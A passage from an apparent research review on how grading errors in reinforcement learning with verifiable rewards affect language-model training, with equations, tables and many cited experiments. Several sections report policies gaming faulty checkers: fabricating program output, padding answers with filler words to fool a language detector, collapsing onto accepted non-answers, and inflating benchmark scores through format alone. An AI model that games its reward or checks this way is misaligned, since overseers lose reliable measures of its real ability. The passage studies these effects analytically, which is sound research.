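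In the equation, if n is zero, σ shrinks toward √(Jw) as w falls. The rate of improvement is then proportional to w^(3/2), and w eventually falls as 1/t², where t is the number of training steps. If n is above zero, σ levels off at √(n(1 − n)), the rate is proportional to w², and w falls only as 1/t. Ten times as much training then cuts the remaining errors to a tenth instead of a hundredth. False positives do not slow improvement in this way, because a policy that is almost always right gives the checker few wrong responses to accept.

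Suppose a checker rejects 10 percent of correct responses and accepts no wrong ones, which is close to what the data from Xu and colleagues implied for a rule-based checker. The equation then gives 94 percent of the error-free learning speed on a problem the policy solves one time in ten, 69 percent on one it solves nine times in ten, and 29 percent on one it solves 99 times in 100. The slowdown is therefore worst on problems where the policy has little left to gain.

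These results depend on several assumptions:

- **The errors are random.** The rates may change during training, but at any moment they must be the same for all correct responses to the problem and the same for all wrong ones.
- **Groups are large and updates are small.** The equation describes average movement, while real groups of eight or sixteen rollouts scatter around it.
- **The policy sometimes solves the problem.** If it never does, there is no correct response to reinforce.
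- **Problems do not affect one another.** The equation tracks accuracy on one training problem and leaves out whatever carries over to new ones.
- **Nothing holds the policy near its starting point.** Many training runs add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the original model. Rad and colleagues show that w then settles where the penalty balances the reward. A lower J leaves more wrong answers at that point, so errors affect the outcome as well as the speed.
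- **Training lasts long enough.** With a fixed budget, slower learning means a lower final score.

### Experiments with injected errors

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems. They treated a test suite's verdict as correct and flipped it at random, independently for each rollout. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of 594 validation problems.

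| J | False-negative rate | False-positive rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The direction of change agrees with the theory in every row. The experiment is weaker evidence that noisy runs eventually catch up, because it stopped after two passes through the data with gaps remaining, and Rad and colleagues leave the final outcome open. The collapse at J = −0.1 was also much faster than the equation predicts, since a J this close to zero should move the policy slowly. One possible reason is that a failing policy writes longer responses. The training software gave zero reward to responses over the length limit, which would have added false negatives and pushed the true J further below zero.

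Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reported much greater tolerance. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the reward of every rollout for a random 40 percent of questions, which gives a J of only 0.2. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from about 5 percent to a peak of 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent without errors. At 50 percent, where J is zero, training collapsed.

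The training data contained 57,000 problems, and the published curves cover 150 steps of 128 problems each. If no problem came up twice in those steps, no reversed verdict could recur, so the errors were effectively random even though they affected whole problems. The experiment used PPO with four rollouts per problem, so the GRPO equation does not strictly apply to it.

Other results from Lv and colleagues suggest that errors are more harmful than they looked on the benchmark. They trained the same model with a reward for using 40 reasoning phrases, such as "First I need to", and never checked its answers. It peaked at 70.21 percent before its responses grew so long that the length limit cut them off. To score that high without answer checks, the model must already have had most of the necessary ability. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 score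 of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, while a Llama model could do so for 3.8 percent.

Llama-3.1-8B was also far less tolerant of grading errors in the experiment by Lv and colleagues. With grading reversed on 30 percent of questions, its MATH-500 score fell to zero, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. They attribute this to the model's weak reasoning ability before training.

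Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, repeated the test on short Python exercises from MBPP, with 16 rollouts per exercise. The reward was the share of three tests that a program passed, and the noise reversed the results for whole groups of rollouts. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, average validation reward late in training was 0.890 without errors and 0.884 with 20 percent of groups reversed. It fell to 0.870 at 30 percent and 0.806 at 40 percent. The small losses are uncertain. At 20 percent, the 95 percent interval for the change runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it reflects only differences between runs on the same 90 problems.

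A format penalty makes these results harder to interpret. A response without a properly marked code block received −0.25, and the noise never changed this penalty. So even when half the groups had reversed test results, the policy could learn to finish its response and present its code properly. At that noise level, the best reward in each run averaged 0.599, above the untrained model's 0.487. Early responses often hit the length limit before reaching an answer, so some of the improvement at every noise level may come from better presentation, which the researchers cannot separate from better programming.

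Whole-group errors are also unusually mild under GRPO. Reversing every reward in a group flips the sign of every advantage, so if this happens to a share p of groups, the average advantage is the true one multiplied by 1 − 2p. Reversing a single rollout's reward can create a training signal where there should be none. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct, their rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, which remains true if the checker reverses all eight. But if it wrongly rejects just one, that rollout gets an advantage of about −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38.

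Lv and colleagues had reversed the grades for whole questions because they expected errors in single rollouts to slow convergence without much affecting the final result. Plesner and colleagues instead found signs that errors in single rollouts lower the final reward more than errors in whole groups. With a 10 percent error rate, the Qwen3 model's final reward was 0.883 for whole groups and 0.863 for single rollouts. For GLM4 9B, the figures were 0.895 and 0.835. The single-rollout figures come from only one or two runs, but they suggest that J alone does not determine how much harm random errors do when groups are small.

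The studies' results also differ partly because of how long they trained. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, performance leveled off, so a slowed run had time to recover most of its loss. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, the error-free run had gained only 8 points by the end, and the run with a J of 0.3 had gained less than half as much.

In *Noise-Corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025) found that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Gupta and Joshi explain that these runs used a fixed number of passes through the data and a KL penalty, either of which can turn slower learning into a lower final score. The runs also lacked clipping, a standard limit on how far one batch of rollouts can change the policy. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the score under noise by about 6 points, so part of the loss may come from the training setup.

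*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested whether more computation can make up for grading errors. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and injected false positives and false negatives at controlled rates. Increasing the number of rollouts per problem did not close the gap in validation accuracy, and each increase helped less than the one before.

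This counts against the practical advice to use more computation, but less clearly against the equation. Rad and colleagues expected both extra rollouts and extra steps to help, but in their equation only extra steps move the policy further. Larger groups bring the advantages closer to their theoretical averages, and once they are close, more rollouts add little. The theory therefore implies the diminishing returns, and a fairer test of "rate, not fate" would train for many more steps.

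### Wrong reference answers in training

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that random flips are a poor model of real mistakes. A rule-based checker always gives the same response the same verdict, so its errors do not average out. Zhu and Kang instead studied wrong reference answers, using labels that earlier researchers had copied from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's incorrect answers. Those researchers had found that training on such labels worked nearly as well as training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang first removed the labels that turned out to be correct, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

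The same model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on these labels than when trained on correct ones. The average loss across the benchmarks grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points when a tenth were wrong to 9.8 points when all were.

Youden's J helps explain the harm. When the reference answer is wrong, the checker rejects every correct response, so the false-negative rate on that problem is 100 percent. J is then the negative of the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong responses that match the label. J is zero if no rollout matches the label, but negative if the label is copied from the policy's mistakes, and more negative when the mistake is more common. Consistent with this, the model earned on average 149 percent more reward with the wrong labels than with the correct ones, because it already tended to give those wrong answers.

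A model trained entirely on wrong labels did slightly better than the untrained model when allowed one attempt per problem, though by this reasoning it should have collapsed. When allowed several attempts, it did worse than the untrained model by up to 6.1 points. The prediction probably fails because the equation treats each problem separately. Learning to put an answer in a box helps on every problem, while learning to answer 12 on one problem does not lead the model to answer 12 on another. Zhu and Kang also trained a model by rewarding any boxed answer, and it did at least as well as the model trained on wrong labels.

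Labels made of random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 were even worse, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. This is surprising, since few rollouts could have matched such labels. The rare matches may have done the damage, because a single success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about +3.9. Zhu and Kang did not test this.

Their other experiment used real human mistakes in BIRD, a collection of questions about databases, each with a reference query in SQL. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected set than on the original. The test set had also been corrected, so the difference does not come from models learning to repeat mistakes in the test.

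Gupta and Joshi reconcile these results with those of Lv and colleagues by noting that one study used random flips and the other used labels that follow the model's own errors. They are right, but the measured losses differ less than the two titles suggest. Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 when rewards were reversed for 40 percent of questions. Zhu and Kang found that, with half the labels wrong, five modified training algorithms, some designed for noisy rewards, scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct labels. The error rates are also not directly comparable, because reversing a question's rewards means every wrong response to it is rewarded, while a wrong label rewards only responses that match it.

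### Which kind of error costs more

In Rad and colleagues' experiment, the policy did better when the checker made only false negatives (16.0 percent) than when it made only false positives (14.6 percent), although J was 0.3 in both cases. They conclude that false positives are especially dangerous, and Gupta and Joshi repeat this as a general finding. The workshop study had the opposite result on school mathematics, where accuracy fell faster as false negatives increased than as false positives did.

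Rad and colleagues present their result as support for their analysis of the last stage of learning. But by that analysis, a checker without false negatives should do better, and here it did worse. The gap J/σ explains the result better, because σ depends on which kind of error the checker makes and on how often the policy is right. A larger gap means faster learning. The table gives the gap for the two checkers with a J of 0.3.

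| How often the policy is right | Gap with no errors | Gap with 70% false negatives | Gap with 70% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 2.97 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 87% | 2.97 | 0.68 | 1.55 |

When J is the same, false positives do more harm on problems the policy solves less than half the time, and false negatives do more harm on problems it solves more than half the time. On a hard problem, false positives mix the few real successes with many wrong responses that also pass. False negatives remove most of the successes, but the remaining ones are rare and so get a large advantage. On an easy problem, false negatives mix the few real failures with many correct responses that are also marked wrong, while false positives remove most of the failures but leave the rest with a large negative advantage.

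Rad and colleagues' model started at about 13 percent accuracy, where the formula gives a gap more than twice as large for false negatives as for false positives. That overstates the difference for groups of eight. With 70 percent false negatives, about 73 percent of groups at this accuracy would contain no accepted response and so provide no training signal. Averaging over all possible groups of eight reduces the gaps to about 0.75 for false negatives and 0.60 for false positives, which better fits the modest difference in the results.

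The workshop study used easier problems. Even small Qwen models probably solve half or more of GSM8K during training, and in that range, according to the formula, false negatives do more harm than false positives. This is the simplest explanation for the disagreement, though nobody has tested it by running both kinds of error on easy and hard problems with the same model. The two studies also differ in subject and model size. The asymmetry also depends on dividing by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO omits that step, so the gap depends only on J and the kind of error should make no difference to the average update.

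Plesner and colleagues tried 25 combinations of false-negative and false-positive rates, but their design could not show which kind of error does more harm. For each group of programs, they randomly decided whether to fail all the correct results and, separately, whether to pass all the wrong ones. If only one of these happened, every program in the group got the same test reward, so the group provided no training signal about correctness. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the signal essentially unchanged. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as advising developers to prioritize precision, but Plesner and colleagues conclude in the current version that their results support no general preference.

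The same researchers also trained policies using language models to judge whether each test would pass. Both judges accepted more than 90 percent of correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision. The policy trained with the smaller judge peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the policy trained with the larger judge reached 0.871. This suggests that false positives from a real judge can harm training. However, there was only one run per judge, and precision also falls when the policy itself gets worse.

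Random false positives are the least dangerous kind because no behavior reliably triggers them. Huang and colleagues' policy collapsed after it found non-answers that its checker accepted, and measuring J on ordinary responses would have done little to predict that collapse. Comparing random errors at equal J is therefore of little help in deciding whether to replace a strict rule-based checker with a more lenient model-based one.

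## Whether models learn the form the checker accepts

Unlike random errors, systematic false negatives give a policy something to adapt to. The argument that they teach form at the expense of correctness has four premises:

1. False negatives follow the form of the answer, so some forms regularly fail and others pass.
2. The policy can produce both a rejected form and an accepted one.
3. Training moves the policy toward the accepted form.
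4. The move costs correctness.

The audits of mathematics checkers and test suites support premise 1, because the rejected answers repeatedly involve the same notations, units and unstated requirements. The effect is not always large, however. Huang and colleagues found that the training reward from their rule-based checker stayed close to the oracle reward throughout a run on mathematics problems. Training experiments can directly test premises 2 and 3, which together describe formatting conformity, but premise 4 needs separate evidence.

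### The group of eight with two false negatives

Suppose again that the policy writes eight rollouts and four are correct, but two of the correct ones use a form that the checker rejects. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. Each accepted rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each rejected rollout gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

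| Rollouts | Advantage with no errors | Advantage with two false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct, accepted form | +1 | +1.73 |
| Two correct, rejected form | +1 | −0.58 |
| Four wrong | −1 | −0.58 |

The update still favors correct answers overall, since the four correct rollouts have an average advantage of +0.58, but the gap between correct and incorrect rollouts has shrunk from 2 to about 1.15. The gap between the two sets of correct rollouts, which differ only in form, is now 2.31.

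This pressure on form arises only when a group contains both forms. If all four correct rollouts use the rejected form, every reward is zero and the group provides no training signal, while if all four use the accepted form, no false negative occurs. Checker failures tend to cluster by problem. Gupta and Joshi cite Xin's finding of an intraclass correlation of 0.53 across eight rollouts, a measure that would be 0 if failures were independent and 1 if every rollout in a group had the same outcome. They caution that problem difficulty may explain part of the clustering. Groups with both forms are therefore probably rarer than they would be if failures were independent. But notation carries over between problems much more readily than answers do, so a policy that learns to write fractions on one problem will probably write them on others.

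### Form and correctness as separate chances

A simple model shows when form gets more of the pressure than correctness. Let c be the chance that a rollout is correct and a the chance that it uses an accepted form. If the two are independent and the checker accepts no wrong answers, the chance of a reward is

R = c × a

and the false-negative rate is 1 − a. As in the equation from Rad and colleagues, a small change in one of the model's internal scores moves a probability p in proportion to p(1 − p). The pressure on each score is therefore

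- on correctness: a × c(1 − c)
- on form: c × a(1 − a)

Dividing the pressure on form by the pressure on correctness gives

(1 − a) / (1 − c)

GRPO's division by the standard deviation multiplies both by the same factor and leaves this ratio unchanged.

| Chance of accepted form (a) | Ratio when c = 0.3 | Ratio when c = 0.6 | Ratio when c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.14 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 0.57 | 1 | 4 |
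| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

Training pushes harder on whichever is further from perfect, correctness or form. If a policy is right 60 percent of the time but uses an accepted form only 20 percent of the time, the push on form is twice as strong as the push on correctness. Once it uses an accepted form 95 percent of the time, with correctness still at 60 percent, the push on form is only an eighth as strong as the push on correctness. Policies therefore learn the accepted form mostly early in training, and this matters more for policies that already solve most of their problems.

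A model may start out rarely using the form the checker accepts. *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, on mathematics questions with images. The training reward required the answer in the form "Answer: X", and the model scored 3.5 percent by that standard. The same outputs scored 43.4 percent when graded by meaning. If nearly all the responses that passed the strict check were right, then a, the share of right answers in the accepted form, was about 0.08. The paper points out that using the strict score to select hard problems would have collected formatting failures instead.

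Under this model, only correct responses are rewarded, so there is no pressure on form when c is zero. A separate format bonus can reward form even when the answer is wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a model that collected its format points while failing the problems. The guide recommends multiplying the format term by correctness instead of adding it, so that a well-formatted wrong answer scores no better than a badly formatted one. A checker with false negatives already combines form and correctness this way, though not by design.

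The model's weak point is its assumption that form and correctness are independent. Converting an answer to the accepted form can introduce a mistake, for instance when a policy rounds 600/7. A form can also be tied to a way of solving problems, so that a policy that adopts the form starts to reason differently. In either case, pressure on a also changes c. The model also assumes that a and c are equally easy to change. A policy can probably learn one notation for all problems faster than it can learn to solve a new kind of problem, so the shift toward form may come earlier than the ratio suggests.

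### Rejected notation and rejected English

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested premises 2 and 3 by adding chosen errors to an otherwise exact checker. The task was to add and subtract a few decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four rollouts per question. They set the difficulty so that both models started at a reward of about 0.2 and reached about 0.9 with an exact checker.

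One faulty checker rejected any correct response that contained `\[`, the LaTeX code that opens a displayed formula. The researchers chose this code because it was the most common formatting pattern in training without grading errors. Another checker rejected correct responses that lacked the code. The table shows the share of 500 new questions that each model answered correctly after training, averaged over 16 attempts per question.

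| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects correct responses with `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct responses without `\[` | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Rejects half of correct responses at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts anything within 10 percent of the answer | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
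| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With the rule against `\[`, the models first stopped using `\[` and then improved much as they would have with an exact checker. Training was slower, but both models finished within about half a point of the error-free result. This is the clearest evidence for premise 3, and it shows that the models conformed to the checker without a lasting loss in performance.

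The exception is OLMo with the rule that required `\[`, which finished 8.9 points below the error-free run. Egashira and colleagues describe systematic false negatives as delaying learning, so this run may have needed more than 500 steps. The result is still a reason not to assume that the other three generalize.

Random false negatives hurt OLMo more than either notation rule did. A policy can learn to avoid triggering a systematic error, after which the false-negative rate falls toward zero and no longer slows learning. Because the policy can't avoid random errors, they keep obscuring its real mistakes until training ends. In this respect, a checker with systematic errors is better than one with random errors, even if both reject many correct answers at first.

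Egashira and colleagues then tested an extreme case in which the checker rejected every response that the language-detection program langdetect classified as English. The false-negative rate started close to 100 percent because both models normally answered in English. Very few groups can have contained a success, but evidently enough did to start the change. The false-negative rate fell quickly and accuracy then rose, after a longer delay than with the notation rule.

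Both models learned to produce responses that the program accepted, but only Qwen did what the rule described. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that led langdetect to misclassify its responses. This filler makes a response worse to read even if the arithmetic is right, and a score based only on the final answer does not measure that.

A model can learn the form a checker accepts only if the checker accepts some of its responses. Egashira and colleagues note that if a checker rejected every response in a subject, no response would earn a reward, and training on that subject could at best stall.

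The researchers found similar patterns with two other training algorithms, with an instruction-tuned model and with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. The task, though, makes it easy for a model to adopt the accepted form without harm. Plain text can express anything a displayed formula can, and a sum of decimals is the same in Chinese. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about forms that are hard to separate from the reasoning behind them.

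### Why the false positives did more damage

The last three rows of the table come from checkers that accepted wrong answers under a simple condition. With the 10 percent tolerance, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100 percent by about step 50. Almost every rollout then earned the reward, so most groups had identical rewards and training plateaued. The word "Certainly" also produced a plateau, while "python" made both models collapse to almost zero.

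In both models, training reinforced the rewarded word and also the way of responding that came with it. The model rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then usually worked the sum correctly. The model rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program and made up the program's output.

To predict which habits do harm, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger. They compute every response's advantage from the oracle reward, then average it over the responses that contain the trigger:

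C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) × Σ A\*(yᵢ), summed over the responses yᵢ in Sₜ

Here Sₜ is the set of responses that contain the trigger t, and A\* is the advantage under a perfect checker. In a group with four correct and four wrong rollouts, the true advantages are +1 and −1. A trigger that appears in three correct rollouts and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5, and the value is −0.5 if it appears in one correct rollout and three wrong ones.

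The researchers then trained OLMo 51 more times, each time with a checker that accepted any response containing a particular three-token phrase. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern.

| Phrase that earned the reward | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | Correct working that uses the phrase at each addition |
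| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | Correct working that includes the phrase |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Correct working without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Repeating the prompt instead of answering |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread during training because they accompany correct answers and are rewarded from the start. The policy eventually gets the reward whether or not its answer is right, and it stops improving. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage can also spread. "Let me verify" and "reason step by" had almost the same conditional advantage, but the rarer phrase died out while the more common one became dominant.

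Average error rates would not have predicted these outcomes. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer initially made fewer false positives than one that accepted them on both sides, but the policies trained with it finished worse. The outcome also depends on whether the policy ever produces the text that triggers the faulty rule. The instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, so the rule had no effect on it.

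False negatives are safer than false positives because a checker that makes only false negatives never rewards a wrong response, so a habit can spread only if it allows correct answers. This rules out the kind of collapse that "python" caused, but not a smaller loss. Egashira and colleagues used conditional advantage only for false positives, but it may also help predict when a false negative would be harmful. If the rejected form usually accompanies good reasoning, a model that abandons the form could lose some of that reasoning too.

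### Conformity in ordinary training

Policies can adapt to their checkers even when nobody plants errors. Gupta and Joshi mention a policy that learned to append a box to its responses to pass Math-Verify. Xiaomi's researchers saw something similar when training the 7-billion-parameter model described in *MiMo* (2025). In the first steps of reinforcement learning, the model mainly adapted to the function that extracts answers, for example by putting its math answers in a box. The team tried to avoid spending steps on this by first giving the model a little supervised training on the expected format. The model with this training started ahead of the one without it but fell behind after 500 steps.

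The same team also penalized responses that mixed languages. This is hard to do fairly because equations and code contain English words whatever the language of the response. They warn that a policy could satisfy the penalty by always answering in English, even when the question is in Chinese, which would be the reverse of what Qwen did in the experiment by Egashira and colleagues.

Measuring form and correctness separately shows how much each contributes. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, scored a 1.5-billion-parameter model in three ways. Strict accuracy required the right answer inside the trained wrapper, lenient accuracy ignored the wrapper, and the tag rate measured how often the wrapper appeared. A short training run raised the tag rate from 9.2 to 53.3 percent and strict accuracy from 5.0 to 17.5 percent, while lenient accuracy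 changed much less. Over 2,000 more steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, strict accuracy also reached 40.8 percent, and the tag rate reached 98.3 percent.

These figures roughly fit the product c × a. At the start of the longer run, multiplying the lenient accuracy of 30.0 percent by the tag rate of 53.3 percent gives a strict accuracy of 16.0 percent, and the measured value was 17.5. At the end of the run, the product was 40.1 percent and the measured value was 40.8. The fit is worse before training, when more than half of the few tagged responses were correct. This suggests that form and correctness were not independent then, though the sample was probably very small.

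Du and colleagues also analyzed the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The features that grew most were active on arithmetic operators, formula delimiters and breaks between steps. About 86 percent of this growth occurred in the first 50 training steps, while reasoning improved more slowly. When they strengthened these features in the untrained model, its strict accuracy rose to 19.2 percent and its tag rate to 60.0 percent, about the same as after the short training run.

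The order of events agrees with the model but does not prove that the checker's wrapper requirement caused the change. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, tested this by changing what the checker required. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the school word problems of GSM8K with a reward that required the answer after four hash signs. In one run, the model's score under this strict rule rose from 11.1 to 75.4 percent. Under a lenient checker that also accepted the last number in the response, the model scored about 71 percent before training and 75 percent after. Nearly all the apparent gain therefore came from the model learning to put its answer in the required place.

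When the reward stopped requiring the hash signs but still required the right answer, the average gain in strict score fell from 62.7 to 7.3 points. For SmolLM2, another small model, it fell from 31.2 points to slightly below zero. These comparisons support premise 3 well, because only the reward requirement changed. They also show that reported scores can overstate improvement. Human annotators who judged a sample of the Qwen model's answers put the real improvement at about 2 to 5 points, and the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been none.

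Chang and colleagues also tested whether the learned form persists when a user asks for a different one. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model put its answer after hash signs in 95 percent of responses when asked to. After training with a reward for boxed answers, that share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs and rose by 2.5 points in the fifth. Most responses without the hash signs boxed the answer instead. There was almost no corresponding loss of accuracy on GSM8K when answers were graded with Math-Verify, which reads either form.

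The independence assumption can fail on a harder test. In 67 of 500 responses to competition problems, a model trained to use hash signs wrote the correct value in a box but a wrong value after the hash signs. In one case, it worked out −50 and then reported 50.

The habit of boxing answers also affects how well models seem to do outside mathematics. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared released models with the base models they were trained from. When asked for a runner's speed, one base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while its trained successor put the letter B in a box. Both answers were right, but a program that reads only boxes credited only the second. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, extraction programs copied from public code measured an average gain of 22.5 points on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. A program that read both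 kinds of answer measured a gain of 4.0 points. By Lyu's calculation, 82 percent of the reported gain came from the change of format.

This figure depends on the model and the extractor. For a 32-billion-parameter pair, the share was only about 2 percent, because the base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked and had little left to learn about form. With an extractor that also looks for letters in the text, format accounted for less of the gain, 56 percent on the comparisons that the extractor could score. Lyu measured evaluation scores, not training rewards, but the results show that policies also use the accepted form in subjects where it was not rewarded.

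### Rewards for form alone

If form accounts for much of the early gain, a reward for form alone should reproduce it. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025; not the Xin who audited checkers) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model whenever its response had a valid mathematical format, whether or not the answer was right. For about 15 steps, the model improved as fast as it did when rewarded for correct answers. By then it had made about 85 percent of its total gain, and with the format reward alone it barely improved afterward.

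The table shows average scores on three competition benchmarks. The last column is the gain from the format reward divided by the gain from the correctness reward.

| Model | Before training | Format reward | Correctness reward | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
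| Llama-3.1-8B with extra mathematics training | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 59% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 101% |

The DeepSeek model scored almost nothing before training, which suggests that the evaluation could parse few of its answers. At the other extreme, the format reward gave Mathstral less than half the gain that the correctness reward did. Part of the effect may be real improvement, because the policies also became more concise, and a concise response is more likely to reach its answer before the length limit. The researchers interpret the results to mean that training activates mathematical ability the model already has.

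The effect also varied in other experiments. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), rewarding any answer that the checker could parse raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 by about 29 points and its average score by about 11, less than correctness rewards did. Lyu cites a test in which rewarding any boxed answer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 13.8 points, about half the gain from correctness rewards. By contrast, most of the format-only gains in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) were under four points. A format reward does little for a model that already presents its answers in a form the checker accepts.

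### The dispute over random rewards

The gains from random rewards are harder to explain, because these rewards favor neither correct answers nor any particular form. They still raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, as mentioned earlier. Gupta and Joshi add that the gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model. Researchers have proposed three main explanations.

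One explanation is that clipping, the limit on each update, favors behavior that the model already produces with high probability, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. Another is that the model had already seen the test problems (contamination), and training made it more likely to recall them. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the first explanation, calculating that the bias from clipping is too small. It argues instead that a stronger model writes fewer wrong responses, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes.

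Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains that contamination cannot fully explain, because the arithmetic problems were newly generated. They also trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on the same responses with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of general training and the other from shortly after training on more specialized data began. When the later checkpoint wrote the responses, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The quality of the responses cannot explain this difference, so it must come from something about the starting model.

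In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every question with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real problems. No run got above 23 percent once they removed the instruction too. The best run exaggerates the typical effect, since random rewards push different runs in different directions. But the contrast suggests that the instruction brings out useful behavior, which random rewards can then reinforce by chance. The instruction asked for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer after four hash signs, so part of the gain may come from more reliable formatting.

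The dispute is unresolved, but it affects how to interpret any experiment with a faulty checker. If a reward that carries no information about correctness can raise a benchmark score by 20 points, a rising score does not show that the policy learned any mathematics from the checker. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend that researchers report results for random and format-only rewards alongside their own, on more than one model family.

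### How models differ from students

Students whose correct answers were marked wrong also changed how they wrote, sometimes for the worse. A model in training can have correct answers marked wrong too, but under very different conditions.

| | Student | Policy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the rule | The assignment, model answers and personal theories | Whatever the prompt states, and otherwise only the rewards |
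| Comparison between answers | A few attempts, one after another | Several answers to the same problem, graded together |
| Number of verdicts | Usually one to three per question | 128,000 in each full run by Egashira and colleagues |
| Appeal | Can ask a person to review the answer | None, unless a developer inspects the rejected answers |

The number of trials probably matters most. The interviewee decided that "from list x" was unnecessary after a single rejection, whereas a policy would have produced many answers with the phrase and many without it. If the checker consistently required the phrase, answers without it would have received less reward, and training would have restored it even if the policy had no correct theory of the checker. The needless rewording that hurt students should therefore be less common in a policy, provided that the checker is consistent and the policy sometimes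 produces the accepted form.

Students have the advantage of some independent sense of being right. When an answer was rejected, they were more likely to keep its meaning if it had been correct, and a student can dismiss a wrong verdict. A policy can't do this because its update depends only on the reward, regardless of what the model could have worked out about the answer.

Appeals helped few students, but they brought some errors to a person's attention. A policy that adapts to its checker makes the checker's errors harder to find. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the false-negative rate fell because the policies stopped writing the rejected forms, but the faulty rule stayed in place. A developer who measured the checker only on responses from late in training would find few wrong rejections and could easily conclude that it had always been accurate.

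## Whether correctness pays for conformity

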